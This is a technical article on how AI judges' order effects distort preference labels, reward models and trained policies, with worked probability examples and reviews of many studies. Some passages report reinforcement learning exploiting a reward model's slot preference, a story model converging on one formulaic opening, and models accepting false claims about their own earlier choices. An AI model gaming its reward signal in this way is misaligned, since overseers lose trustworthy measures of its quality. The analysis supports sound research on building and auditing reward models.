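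Repeating a judgment in the same order doesn't remove an order effect, however many times it is repeated. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, compared ten judgments in one fixed order with ten in balanced orders. Their judges rated one text at a time by choosing from a list of score descriptions, so the order effect depended on position in that list. Balanced orders agreed better with human ratings for 8 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and never did detectably worse. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. Since the judges ran at temperature 0, the fixed-order repeats were probably near-copies of each other. Some of the gain may therefore have come from averaging over ten different prompts rather than from cancelling the order effect.

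## What should be done when the two orders disagree?

A judge that sees each pair in both orders will sometimes give conflicting verdicts. If the team can read the judge's probabilities, averaging them over both orders keeps the most information, and averaging log-odds instead also avoids the shrinkage described earlier. If the team has only verdicts, it can count a conflict as a tie, which keeps every pair, or it can discard the pair, which leaves cleaner labels but a smaller and easier dataset.

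The next table applies the common rules to many pairs like the running example (Δ = 0.4, b = 0.8), where the judge picks output i 76.9% of the time when it comes first and 40.1% when it comes second. It assumes the judge samples each verdict independently. A tie counts as half a win, and the last column is the log-odds of i's share of wins.

| Rule | Judge calls per pair | Pairs kept | i's share of the labels | Implied gap |
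|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label in random order | 1 | 100% | 58.5% | 0.34 |
| Both orders, probabilities averaged | 2 | 100% | 58.5% | 0.34 |
| Both orders, a conflict counts as a tie | 2 | 100% | 58.5% | 0.34 |
| Both orders, a random draw settles a conflict | 2 | 100% | 58.5% | 0.34 |
| Both orders, conflicting pairs discarded | 2 | 44.7% | 69.0% | 0.80 |
| Two votes per order, 2–2 splits discarded | 4 | 60.9% | 71.7% | 0.93 |
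| Two votes per order, only unanimous pairs kept | 4 | 11.4% | 83.2% | 1.60 |

### One label in random order

The option that needs the fewest judgments is to ask the judge once per pair, with the order chosen at random. Half of the labels then come from each order, so i's expected share of the preferences is (76.9% + 40.1%) / 2 = 58.5%. Neither output gains an advantage from its position in the long run, but position still decides many individual labels, and the team can't tell which ones.

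*UniSRM* (2026), which describes a reward model for speech, randomly shuffles the two recordings in each pair. It then removes contradictory labels by looking for cycles among recordings of the same text, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. This catches only some of the labels that were determined by order. Suppose three recordings are equally good and the judge always picks the first one it hears. If each pair is shuffled randomly, the three verdicts form a cycle a quarter of the time. Otherwise they form a consistent but meaningless ranking, which passes the filter.

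### Averaging the two probabilities

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on AI labels averaged over both orders. Their judges were three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 language model. The judge wrote out its reasoning about two candidate outputs, and the researchers then read the probabilities it gave to the answers "1" and "2". They did this in both orders and averaged each output's probabilities.

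The average is a soft label, such as 0.585 for i and 0.415 for j. The loss is the pairwise loss given earlier, except that t can now take any value between 0 and 1. A soft label of 0.585 has the same expected value as a single label collected in random order, without the noise of sampling a verdict. It can also preserve a preference that verdicts at temperature 0 would hide, as in the running example.

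The researchers measured order effects on a summarization task:

| Judge | Same slot preferred in both orders | Slot favoured in those cases | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 18% | First (94%) | 78.0% |
| PaLM 2 S | 21% | Second (91%) | 73.8% |
| PaLM 2 XS | 56% | Second (99%) | 62.7% |

The judges generated their reasoning at temperature 0, so chance probably contributed little to these rates. But the rates may understate the problem for the full dataset, because the test used only pairs on which a human annotator had been highly confident, and such pairs tend to have large quality gaps.

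Even the smallest judge produced useful labels. A reward model trained on its averaged labels agreed with 66.4% of held-out human preferences, compared with 74.2% for one trained on the largest judge's labels. When a model was then trained with the smallest judge's labels, people preferred its summaries 68% of the time over those of a baseline fine-tuned on example summaries without reinforcement learning. The figure for the largest judge was 71%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues did not train a reward model on labels from a single order, so the results don't show how much averaging contributed.

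Lee and colleagues also avoided ordering altogether by having their smallest judge score each summary on its own from 1 to 10, and they used that score directly in reinforcement learning. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a model trained through the same judge's pairwise labels. Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to using the judge directly and to scoring fresh outputs instead of relying on a reward model trained on old ones. Avoiding the order effect may also have helped.

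Averaging the two orders does not always make a judge much more accurate. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared one order with the average of both for 18 judges on 1,850 preference pairs. After correction for the number of tests, only Gemini 3 Flash improved significantly, by 6.1 percentage points on held-out pairs from JudgeBench, where it often changed its verdict after expressing high confidence. Qwen3.6 became significantly less accurate because averaging needs a valid answer in both orders. It had judged 67 pairs correctly in the original order, but these counted as errors because its answers in the swapped order were invalid.

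### Counting a conflict as a tie

If only verdicts are available, a team can give i a score of 1 when it wins in both orders, 0 when it loses in both, and one half when the verdicts conflict. With p1 as i's chance of winning from the first slot and p2 as its chance from the second, the expected score is

p1·p2 + ½[p1(1 − p2) + p2(1 − p1)] = (p1 + p2) / 2

This is again 58.5%. Including both verdicts as separate training examples has the same effect, because two opposite labels on one pair push the reward model towards equal scores.

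Judging a pair in both orders reduces noise, but so does using the second call to label another pair. For a thousand pairs like the running example, the typical error in i's share is 1.6 percentage points with one label per pair and 1.0 with both orders. Labeling two thousand pairs once each takes as many calls as labeling a thousand in both orders, and gives an error of 1.1 points. If outputs are easy to generate, a team that only wants training data may therefore do better to label more pairs once each, in random order, though it would learn much less about how the judge responds to order.

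A random draw is a poor way to settle conflicts between the two orders. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) has the judge compare candidate solutions in both orders and picks a winner at random if the verdicts disagree. When the judge can't declare a tie, the result has the same distribution as a single verdict with the order chosen at random, but requires twice as many judge calls. The only benefit of the second call is a record of which pairs got different verdicts when the order changed.

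Whatever rule is used to resolve disagreements, it is worth keeping a record of which pairs are order-sensitive. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, reports these pairs separately because an average would hide them. It also treats the pair as the statistical unit, since counting the two verdicts as independent observations would double the apparent sample size.

### Discarding conflicting pairs

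If the team keeps a pair only when both verdicts agree, i survives as the winner with probability p1·p2 and j with probability (1 − p1)(1 − p2). In the running example, these are 30.8% and 13.9%, so 44.7% of pairs remain and i wins 69.0% of them. Dividing the first probability by the second gives i's odds among the pairs that remain:

[p1 / (1 − p1)] × [p2 / (1 − p2)] = e^(Δ + b) × e^(Δ − b) = e^(2Δ)

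The order term cancels, so i's share is 69.0% whether b is 0, 0.8 or 2. But the log-odds are now 2Δ instead of Δ, because each surviving label required the judge to pick the same output twice. A Bradley-Terry model can fit the doubled gaps by doubling every score, and halving the fitted scores recovers the original ones. The uneven shrinkage from averaging probabilities has no such simple correction.

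This result assumes that verdicts are sampled independently and that the order term is equally strong in both orders. At temperature 0, a judge's two verdicts disagree exactly when the gap is smaller than the order term. The pair in the running example would therefore always be discarded, and the judge's preferred output would win every time among the remaining pairs, whatever the size of the gap.

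Discarding also changes which pairs are in the dataset, as the formula shows for a judge that samples its verdicts:

| Quality gap Δ | Pairs kept if b = 0.8 | Pairs kept if b = 2 | Better output's share of kept labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.8% | 21.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.4 | 44.7% | 22.3% | 69.0% |
| 1 | 53.6% | 29.1% | 88.1% |
| 2 | 73.8% | 50.0% | 98.2% |
| 3 | 88.3% | 72.8% | 99.8% |

Suppose half of a dataset's pairs have a gap of 0 and half have a gap of 3. With b = 0.8, only a third of the pairs the rule keeps have a gap of 0. The rule still keeps 42.8% of the evenly matched pairs, whose labels are arbitrary, because the judge happened to pick the same output twice.

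The same selection occurs with real judges. In the tests by Brocai and Becker described earlier, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders on 66% of close pairs of school texts and 96% of far pairs. If a dataset had equal numbers of each, discarding the pairs with inconsistent verdicts would reduce the share of close pairs from 50% to about 41%. Losing close pairs matters more for a reward model, which will have to choose between similar outputs, than for a ranking.

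Ties in human data pose the same problem. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of AI models, and 21.1% where the two models were nearly equal. Dropping the ties instead of counting each as half a vote made the differences between models look larger and easier to detect.

The strict rule, which MT-Bench uses, can discard most of the pairs when the judge is unstable. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) tested models that compare edited images. One judge, qwen3.5, reversed its verdict on 60.9% of pairs when the order changed but on only 10.5% when the researchers repeated the same question. The strict rule would therefore leave at most 39.1% of the pairs. A more lenient version also keeps a pair if the judge picks a winner in one order and declares a tie in the other.

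Discarding conflicting verdicts also changes each judge's influence on a panel. Zhao and colleagues point out that the judges with the most conflicting verdicts lose the most votes. This may be desirable, since those judges' verdicts are noisier, but Zhao and colleagues kept all votes in their main analysis.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used the discard rule while training models to write stories. At each step, the model being trained wrote two responses to a prompt, and a judge compared them in both orders. The training program added the two verdicts and dropped the pair if the sum was zero. An unreadable verdict counted as zero, so one readable verdict could be enough to keep a pair. In the running example, if the judge's answer is readable only when i comes first, i wins 76.9% of the labels and the swap provides no protection. A team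 can avoid this by requiring two valid verdicts, though it will lose more pairs.

### One dataset, two estimates

The choice of rule for handling disagreements can change a finding by a factor of three. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI judges favour responses from their own model family. Judges from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared responses from all four in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total. No judge assessed its own responses. The judges contradicted themselves between the two orders on 55.4% of pairs, ranging from 42.1% for Qwen to 78.8% for Gemma.

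When conflicts counted as half a win, judges gave their own family 6.7 percentage points more support than expected from the other judges and families. Counting only pairs with consistent verdicts raised the figure to 21.1 points. The first estimate is diluted because every conflicting pair contributes zero, even if the judge had some preference for its own family. If all the judges had contradicted themselves equally often, regardless of which responses they saw, removing the conflicting pairs would have raised the estimate only to about 15 points. The rest of the increase must come from differences in which pairs remained. Awuni and colleagues therefore treat 21.1 as a sensitivity check, not a corrected estimate.

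Counting conflicts as ties can also create an apparent preference. Laurito and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between two descriptions of the same product, academic paper or film. They reported an "AI-AI bias", meaning that the models preferred descriptions written by language models to those written by people. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the data to test whether each model had an additional preference for its own writing.

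Llama 3.1 70B's apparent bias against its own product descriptions disappears if we exclude the pairs where its choice changed with the order. Over all pairs, it chose its own descriptions over human ones 63% of the time, 19.5 percentage points less often than it chose other models' descriptions. Its choice changed with the order for 72% of the pairs containing its own descriptions and only 26% of those containing other models'. Each of these pairs adds one win for the model-written text and one for the human text, which pulls the share towards 50%. Among the remaining pairs, Llama chose its own descriptions 1.9 points more often than other models'.

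These figures are consistent. If conflicts count as half a win, a 63% share with conflicts in 72% of comparisons implies that Llama chose its own text in about 96% of the remaining comparisons. The same calculation gives about 94% for the other models' descriptions. Mixtral 8x22B had the opposite problem, as its apparent preference for its own descriptions shrank from 12.1 points to 0.2.

The small positive figure for Llama is weak evidence that it prefers its own text. With 109 products, the figure rests on only about 30 comparisons involving Llama's own descriptions, and discarding conflicts makes these a selected group. Żatuchin could compare own and other descriptions in this way for only four combinations of model and task. Across all the data, with conflicts included, the average advantage of a model's own text was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin runs a company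 that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses this as a competing interest.

### Several votes in each order

Collecting more votes can keep some pairs that a single swap would discard. With two votes per order in the running example, i gets at least three of the four votes 43.6% of the time, j does 17.2% of the time, and the rest are 2–2 splits. Discarding the splits leaves 60.9% of pairs, of which i wins 71.7%.

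When the votes are balanced between the two orders, a lead of m votes favours i with odds of e^(mΔ), whatever the order term. A three-to-one vote gives odds of e^(2Δ), the same as two matching verdicts after a single swap, and a four-to-none vote gives e^(4Δ). A team that records only the winner loses the information in the size of the lead. With eight votes, i wins 75.9% of the pairs that aren't tied, and with enough votes it would win them all, even though the gap is still only 0.4.

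In *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle*, Bao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used Llama 2 chat models as judges. The judge first answered the user's question, then used its answer as a reference to criticize two candidate responses and pick the one that was better for humanity. The researchers sampled several verdicts at temperature 0.3, with each response appearing equally often as A and as B, and kept the majority choice if it led by at least two votes.

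When the number of valid votes is even, the lead is also even, so this margin removes only exact ties. It removes results with a lead of one only when an unreadable verdict leaves an odd number of votes.

On about 45,000 prompts from a dataset of requests for help, the scheme gave these results:

| Judge | Votes per pair | Pairs kept | Reward model accuracy | Average length in tokens: chosen, rejected |
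|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 4 | 17,992 | 74.5% | 234, 182 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6 | 19,141 | 75.9% | 236, 186 |
| Llama 2 13B | 8 | 19,259 | 75.9% | 236, 185 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4 | 27,371 | 80.7% | 236, 132 |
| Llama 2 70B | 6 | 30,265 | 81.1% | 236, 137 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8 | 30,358 | 81.1% | 236, 137 |

Going from six votes to eight added almost no pairs and no accuracy. Bao and colleagues suggest that six votes had already captured the judge's range of answers. At a temperature of 0.3, a judge mostly repeats its answer within each order, so if it chooses by position, more votes will tend to produce the same tie.

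Without voting, the reward model's accuracy fell from 80.0% to 64.8% on a different test of the same kind of request. Voting combines repeated sampling, balanced slots and the removal of tied pairs, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the drop when voting was removed. More sampling doesn't always help. When Lee and colleagues averaged the judge's probabilities over several sampled chains of reasoning, agreement with human labels fell.

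### What swapping leaves in the labels

Swapping the order does not correct for a judge's preference for longer responses. With the Llama 2 70B judge, the responses that won the balanced votes averaged about 100 tokens longer than those that lost, and adding votes barely changed the difference, though some of the longer responses were surely better.

A model trained on balanced labels can also become wordier. After training on averaged AI labels, Lee and colleagues' summarizer wrote 164 characters per summary, up from 132. People preferred its summaries to the baseline's 71% of the time, but adjusting for length lowered the estimate to 59%. A summarizer trained on human labels had similar results, averaging 161 characters and winning 73% of the time before adjustment and 61% after, so the tendency isn't specific to AI judges.

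Judges' preference for their own model family also appeared in data that showed every pair in both orders. In one of the runs by Raychev and colleagues, the story-writing model converged on a formula even though the comparisons were balanced. When its ratings peaked, 94% of its stories began with the same line.

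## How does an order effect get into a reward model?

An order effect can reach a pointwise reward model only through the labels. A pairwise reward model can also learn to favour one position during training, even if the judge who supplied the labels did not.

### What a pointwise model learns from distorted labels

Suppose a team collects many pairs like the running example (Δ = 0.4, b = 0.8). Output i always comes from a new model and output j from an old one, and the two models write in recognizably different styles. The training loss is smallest when the reward model's predicted probability matches the share of labels that the new model wins. The learned gap is therefore the log-odds of that share, which depends on how often the interface put the new model first:

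| Comparisons with the new model first | Share of labels the new model wins | Learned gap (true gap 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 76.9% | 1.20 |
| 75% | 67.7% | 0.74 |
| 50% | 58.5% | 0.34 |
| 25% | 49.3% | −0.03 |
| 0% | 40.1% | −0.40 |

Randomizing the order shrinks the gap that the reward model learns, because averaging the probabilities from the two orders pulls the result towards 50%. The reward model still scores the new model higher. If the order depends on which model wrote each response, the reward model learns part of the slot's effect as a difference in quality. It learns three times the true gap if the new model always comes first, and it learns that the old model is better if the new model always comes second.

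A pointwise reward model can learn an order effect only if something in the text indicates its source, such as its length or favourite phrases. If slot position is unrelated to anything in the text, the model can fit the extra wins from a favoured slot only by memorizing individual training examples.

Testing on held-out pairs from the same dataset won't expose the error, because those labels have the same distortion. A reward model with a learned gap of 1.2 predicts that the new model will win 76.9% of the time, and it does win that often in the held-out labels. A reward model with the correct gap of 0.4 would fit those labels worse. To detect the error, the team needs test labels from judges who saw the new model's response equally often in each slot.

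### When a pairwise model learns the slot itself

As noted earlier, a pairwise model can learn to favour the first slot if it always reads the chosen output there. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, start from a loss with this weakness:

loss = −log r(x, y_w, y_l)

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the chosen output, y_l is the rejected one, and r is the model's probability that the first output it reads is better. A model that returned 0.99 for every input would have a loss of only 0.01 without comparing the outputs at all. To counter this, Tang and colleagues randomized the order, which makes the average loss

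loss = −½ log r(x, y_w, y_l) − ½ log(1 − r(x, y_l, y_w))

A model that always returns 0.99 now has a loss of 2.31. The best constant answer is 0.5, with a loss of 0.69, which is no better than guessing. Training on every pair in both orders has the same effect but doubles the computation for each pass through the data.

Training does little to remove a small preference for one slot. Suppose a model favors the chosen output by 0.4 in log-odds, and also adds 0.2 to the log-odds of whichever output it reads first. Averaged over the two orders, this raises its loss from 0.513 to 0.518, or less than 1%. But the model's probability for the chosen output is 65% when that output comes first and 55% when it comes second.

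Tang and colleagues found that randomization did not completely remove the slot preference. They therefore ran the model on each pair in both orders and chose y₁ over y₂ if r(x, y₁, y₂) was greater than r(x, y₂, y₁).

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, built a similar comparison into training. Their model gives one score to a text that contains the prompt and both responses. The loss uses the score with the chosen response first minus the score with the chosen response second. Swapping the responses exchanges the two scores, so the difference changes sign but not size, and the verdict can't depend on the order. To score a single response during reinforcement learning, a developer can leave the second response blank, but the model was trained only on texts with two responses.

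None of these methods corrects the labels. If annotators always saw the new model's response first, the labels still favor that model in 76.9% of pairs, no matter how thoroughly the training program shuffles them.

A pairwise model could in principle recover the true gap if the annotators saw varied orders and the team recorded them. The team would feed the model each pair in the order the annotator saw. If the model accurately learned i's win rate in each order, averaging the two log-odds would give the true gap of 0.4. Shuffling the pairs again before training discards the order information and leaves a gap of 0.34.

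### Training judges to ignore the slot

Some pairwise reward models are language models that write a critique before giving a verdict. Developers can train them with reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts. How strongly this discourages an order effect depends on whether each reward is based on a single verdict or on the verdicts for both orders of a pair.

Suppose that i is the correct choice for the judge in the running example. Over both orders, 58.5% of the judge's verdicts are right, compared with 59.9% if it had no order effect. If it earns a reward for each correct verdict, the order effect reduces its reward by about 2%. If it earns a reward only when both verdicts on a pair are right, it succeeds 30.8% of the time, compared with 35.8% without the order effect, so its reward falls by about 14%. A judge that always picks the first output would earn half the maximum reward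 under the first rule and nothing under the second.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a both-orders rule in *Writing-Zero* to choose training examples for a judge of creative writing. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to critique 1,000 pairs of texts in both orders and score each text from 0 to 10. Claude gave the first text the higher score about 60% of the time. The team kept a pair only if Claude agreed with the known preference in both orders, which left 500 pairs. They fine-tuned a Qwen3-32B model on both orders of each pair, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

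During reinforcement learning, Jia and colleagues also gave less weight to correct verdicts for whichever position the judge was currently favouring. If the judge prefers the first text in 60 of the 100 comparisons in a training batch, a correct verdict for the first text gets a weight of 40/50 = 0.8, and one for the second gets 60/50 = 1.2. The weighting was meant to reduce fluctuations between batches, since training on balanced pairs already moved the average share of verdicts for each position towards 50%.

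This weight depends only on the total for the batch. If a judge favours the first slot on 50 pairs and the second slot on the other 50, both weights are 1, and the method has no effect. Rewarding the judge only when it is right in both orders would discourage that pattern too.

A different approach is to train a judge that evaluates each output separately. *J1* (2025) describes language models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before they judge. It also describes pointwise versions trained from pairwise labels alone, and reports that they mitigated position bias.

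### How much order sensitivity remains after training

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tests five trained judges with the responses in a fixed order, in the opposite order, and in random order. The paper's own judge, Rubric-ARM, first writes a list of criteria for the prompt and then checks both responses against it. The next table gives accuracy on PPE-IFEval, the instruction-following test where RRM-7B's accuracy differed so much between the two orders. The last column gives the difference between each judge's best and worst results across the three settings, averaged over six tests.

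| Judge | Order 1 | Order 2 | Random order | Average variation, six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 29.6 | 75.8 | 51.0 | 22.1 |
| RM-R1-7B (DeepSeek version) | 52.8 | 54.7 | 51.0 | 6.2 |
| RM-R1-7B (Qwen version) | 54.8 | 50.4 | 55.2 | 4.6 |
| Rubric-RM | 70.8 | 67.2 | 67.0 | 2.5 |
| Rubric-ARM | 71.8 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 1.3 |

RRM-7B scored highest of the five judges in order 2, but its average over the two fixed orders is 52.7%, barely better than guessing. If the correct response was always in the same slot and all the pairs were alike, the scores from the two orders would imply a quality gap of 0.14 and an order term of about 1.0 in size. RRM-7B's score changed by almost the same amount between orders on IFBench, another instruction-following test, where it scored 30.2 and 74.2.

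Similar accuracy in both orders can hide an order effect too. If the correct response comes first in half of a test's pairs, a judge that always picks the first response scores 50% both before and after every pair is reversed. RRM-7B's large swings suggest that the correct responses in PPE-IFEval and IFBench are mostly in the same position, so these two tests can reveal an order effect. On the other four tests, low variation is weaker evidence that a judge has no order effect. Checking whether each judge picked the same response in both orders would avoid this problem.

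The paper credits Rubric-ARM's stability partly to shuffling the responses during reinforcement learning. But the five judges differ in their base models, training data and methods, and Rubric-RM, which used no reinforcement learning, varied by only 2.5 points on average. Rubric-ARM's judge also samples its verdicts at temperature 1, so chance may explain some of its remaining variation. Training the same judge with and without shuffling would measure the effect directly.

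Models that judge images can be just as sensitive to order. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) tests general vision-language models as judges of image generation and editing. Without written criteria, the gap between their preferences in forward and reverse order was 30.2 to 34.6. The gap was 27.8 to 31.6 with criteria that the models wrote without examples, and 8.9 to 10.3 with criteria based on human preference examples.

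These models weren't specifically trained as reward models, so the results don't show how much order sensitivity remains after such training. They do suggest that a judge with clear criteria relies less on position. The gap was similar across models of different sizes, which is a reason not to rely on a larger judge alone.

### Verdicts that nobody maps back

Swapping can itself introduce label errors. After a program shows the outputs in reverse order, it has to translate "the first one" back to the right output. If it skips this step, it records the preference backwards.

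Suppose a program swaps half of the pairs at random and never maps the verdicts back. If the judge has no order effect, output i wins half of the recorded comparisons in the long run, however good it is. With the judge from the running example, the output the program listed first would win 68.4% of them, regardless of quality. A pointwise model would learn nothing about quality from such data.

The same mistake is worse when a team judges every pair in both orders and discards conflicts. A judge that picks output i both times answers "first" and then "second", which looks like a contradiction if the answers aren't mapped back to the outputs. A judge that answers "first" both times looks consistent. The team therefore discards the pairs on which the judge chose by content and keeps those on which it chose by slot. In the running example, 55.3% of pairs would remain, and the output that came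 first in the original order would win 83.2% of them.

A few pairs with an obvious winner, such as a correct solution against random words, would reveal both mistakes. If the correct solution doesn't win in both orders after mapping, something is wrong with the judge or the records.

Errors of this general kind can go unnoticed for a long time. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

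### Would a judge notice a reversed label?

Wu's experiment suggests that showing annotators their recorded choices and asking them to confirm them would miss most reversals. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After some pairs, they saw the response they had supposedly chosen and were asked to explain why they chose it. In four of these cases per person, it was the response they had rejected.

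Participants objected in only 18 of the 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected. Psychologists call this choice blindness. The effect first appeared in experiments with photographs of faces, in which people defended choices they had not made.

The written explanations suggest that many participants retained something of their original judgment. In 69 undetected cases, the explanation fitted the response the participant had chosen, and in 42 it fitted the substitute. The explanations in the other 71 were too vague to classify. AI raters classified the explanations, although Wu describes manual checks of the first round.

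The study shows that a plausible explanation is poor evidence of a correct label, but not that 91% of preference labels are unreliable. Participants made their choices before the substitution, and the page showed only one response, without the alternative or an identifying letter. An audit that displayed both responses again would be easier for annotators to get right.

People's explanations of their choices are also a poor way to detect an order effect. Wu cites an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason.

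Wu also told 15 language models that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. The models could still see their earlier answer in the conversation. When that answer contained the choice without any reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Asking a model to judge the pair again in a new conversation would be a better check than asking it to confirm a recorded choice.

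### What reversed labels do to a reward model

In an experiment separate from the choice-blindness study, Wu reversed a random share of the labels in HH-RLHF, a collection of 160,800 human comparisons of chatbot responses, and then trained pointwise reward models on the data. One model used DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and the other used Gemma 2, with 2 billion.

If a share f of labels is reversed at random, an output that should win with probability p wins with probability p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f. The next table shows the formula's predictions for two invented gaps, alongside the accuracy that Wu's DeBERTa model lost on unaltered test labels.

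| Labels reversed | Predicted gap (true gap 0.4) | Predicted gap (true gap 3) | DeBERTa's loss of accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 | 1.83 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 0.24 | 1.22 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.76 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 17.4 |

Accuracy falls slowly because it depends only on which output has the higher score. As long as fewer than half of the labels are reversed, the better output still wins most often, but its lead shrinks. In Wu's experiment, the average lead halved when 16.3% of labels were reversed for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. The formula predicts halving at 25% for very small gaps and sooner for larger ones. Gemma's figure is above that 25% limit, so it must also reflect how the model learned or how Wu fitted the curve.

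When the display order is random, an order term of 0.8 reduces the learned gap for a pair with a gap of 0.4 as much as reversing 7% of the labels at random. An order term of 2 reduces it as much as reversing about 29%. For a pair with a gap of 3, the equivalents are only 1.5% and 10%. A moderate order effect would therefore barely change a reward model's accuracy, but a strong one could remove more than half of the learned gap on close pairs.

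Wu also found that reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest leads almost destroyed the signal in both reward models, while reversing the 30% with the largest leads left it mostly intact. Wu reversed every label in the selected group, which teaches the model the opposite of the original preference. An order effect also changes the most verdicts on close pairs, but if the display order is random, it can at worst make those labels uninformative. It could do about as much damage as Wu's reversal only if the weaker output usually appeared in the favoured slot.

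### From the reward model to the final policy

The most direct evidence that an order effect can reach the policy, the model that developers train using the reward model, is a remark by Tang and colleagues. They found that reinforcement learning could easily exploit their pairwise model's remaining preference for one slot if they compared each pair in only one order, and that this could lead to unintended behaviour, so they compared every pair in both orders.

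They give no measurements of the problem and don't explain how the exploitation worked. A policy can't choose its own slot, but training could reward outputs that happen to strengthen the judge's slot preference, or it could credit the policy with a lead that came from always placing its output first.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* describes similar precautions in the Rubric-ARM project. When training on stored pairs, the team kept only those with the same verdict in both orders. During live reinforcement learning, the judge compared each new response with a reference response in both orders, and the new response received a reward of 0, ½ or 1 for winning neither, one or both comparisons.

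A Qwen2.5-7B model trained this way averaged 55.4 on a set of instruction-following and preference tests, compared with 52.3 when RM-R1 supplied the reward and 46.8 before training. The two judges differ in accuracy as well as order sensitivity, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 55.4 and 52.3 comes from order sensitivity.

An order-sensitive judge can still improve a policy. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, the judge compared two images from the same generator in a single call and rewarded the winner. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the generator's score on GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts, rose from 0.66 to 0.80. Since both images came from the same generator, a preference for one position would mostly add noise to the rewards, as long as the images' positions were unrelated to their content.

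Wu tested the step after the reward model more simply. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and a reward model picked the best. Wu then scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. When half of the first model's training labels had been reversed, its picks scored no better than random ones. But the scores it gave its own picks kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen apparent progress.

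That experiment used random reversals instead of labels from a judge with an order effect, and it selected among finished responses instead of training a policy. Neither Wu nor Tang and colleagues followed an order effect from the original labels through to a trained policy. To do so, a team could have one judge label the same pairs twice, once with responses from one source always first and once in random order, then train a reward model and a policy on each set of labels and compare the policies in balanced order. The learned gaps in the first table suggest that the policy from the one-sided labels should write more like the source that came first, and that the policy from the random-order labels should improve more slowly than it would with a judge that ignored position.

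## How do the generator and its settings bias preference data?

Judging every pair in both orders removes the advantage a response gets from its position, but not an advantage that comes from the text itself, such as length. If one response in each pair usually comes from a stronger model, every trait of that model's writing will predict the label, whether or not the judge cared about it. The same can happen if one response is generated with a higher temperature, a longer length limit or a different system prompt.

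### How a harmless habit gets credit for winning

Suppose a strong model's answers are more accurate than a weak model's, and judges therefore prefer them 73.1% of the time, a quality gap of 1. The strong model also uses bullet points in 80% of its answers, chosen at random, and the weak model in 20%. The judges don't care about bullet points. When only one answer in a pair has them, that answer comes from the strong model 94% of the time, so the bulleted answer wins 70.4% of these pairs. A reward model whose only input was whether an answer had bullet points would learn a gap of 0.87 in their favour.

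Accuracy is hard to check and bullet points are easy to spot, so a reward model may rely on the bullet points, though it would have no use for them if it recognized accuracy perfectly. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar explain that separating two features requires data with every combination of them. Strongly correlated features take a great deal of data to separate, and perfectly correlated ones can't be separated at all. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) prove this last point for what they call artifacts, features such as length or formatting that have nothing to do with the prompt. The padded answers described earlier pose the same problem.

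Settings can create such features even when one model writes both answers. A low length limit may cut off one side's answers in mid-sentence. An instruction to be warm in the system prompt may fill one side's answers with greetings. A high temperature produces more unusual words and more mistakes, so if judges penalize the mistakes, the reward model may learn to give unusual words lower scores.

### Predicting labels from the generators' names

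Li and colleagues measured how well a program could predict the preferences in three video benchmarks without seeing any video. For each pair in one-fifth of the data, the program picked the video from whichever generator had beaten the other more often in the remaining four-fifths. The next table compares it with the nine reward models they tested.

| Benchmark | Generators | Accuracy from generator names alone | VideoReward | Best of the nine reward models |
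|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 12 | 77.4% | 73.2% | 77.5% |
| GenAI-Bench | 10 | 74.1% | 69.9% | 80.8% |
| VBench-2.0 | 4 | 78.2% | 50.6% | 66.2% |

This doesn't show that the human labels are wrong, since stronger generators make better videos. In VideoGen-RewardBench, the generators' win rates range from 16.8% to 80.9%. If the quality gap between two generators is 1.2, fair judges will prefer the better one's videos 76.9% of the time, and a program given only the generators' names will be right equally often.

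The comparison also favours the program because it learned from labels in the same benchmark, while the reward models had to generalize from other data. The two best reward models on GenAI-Bench beat it by more than six points, so they must have used some information about the individual videos.

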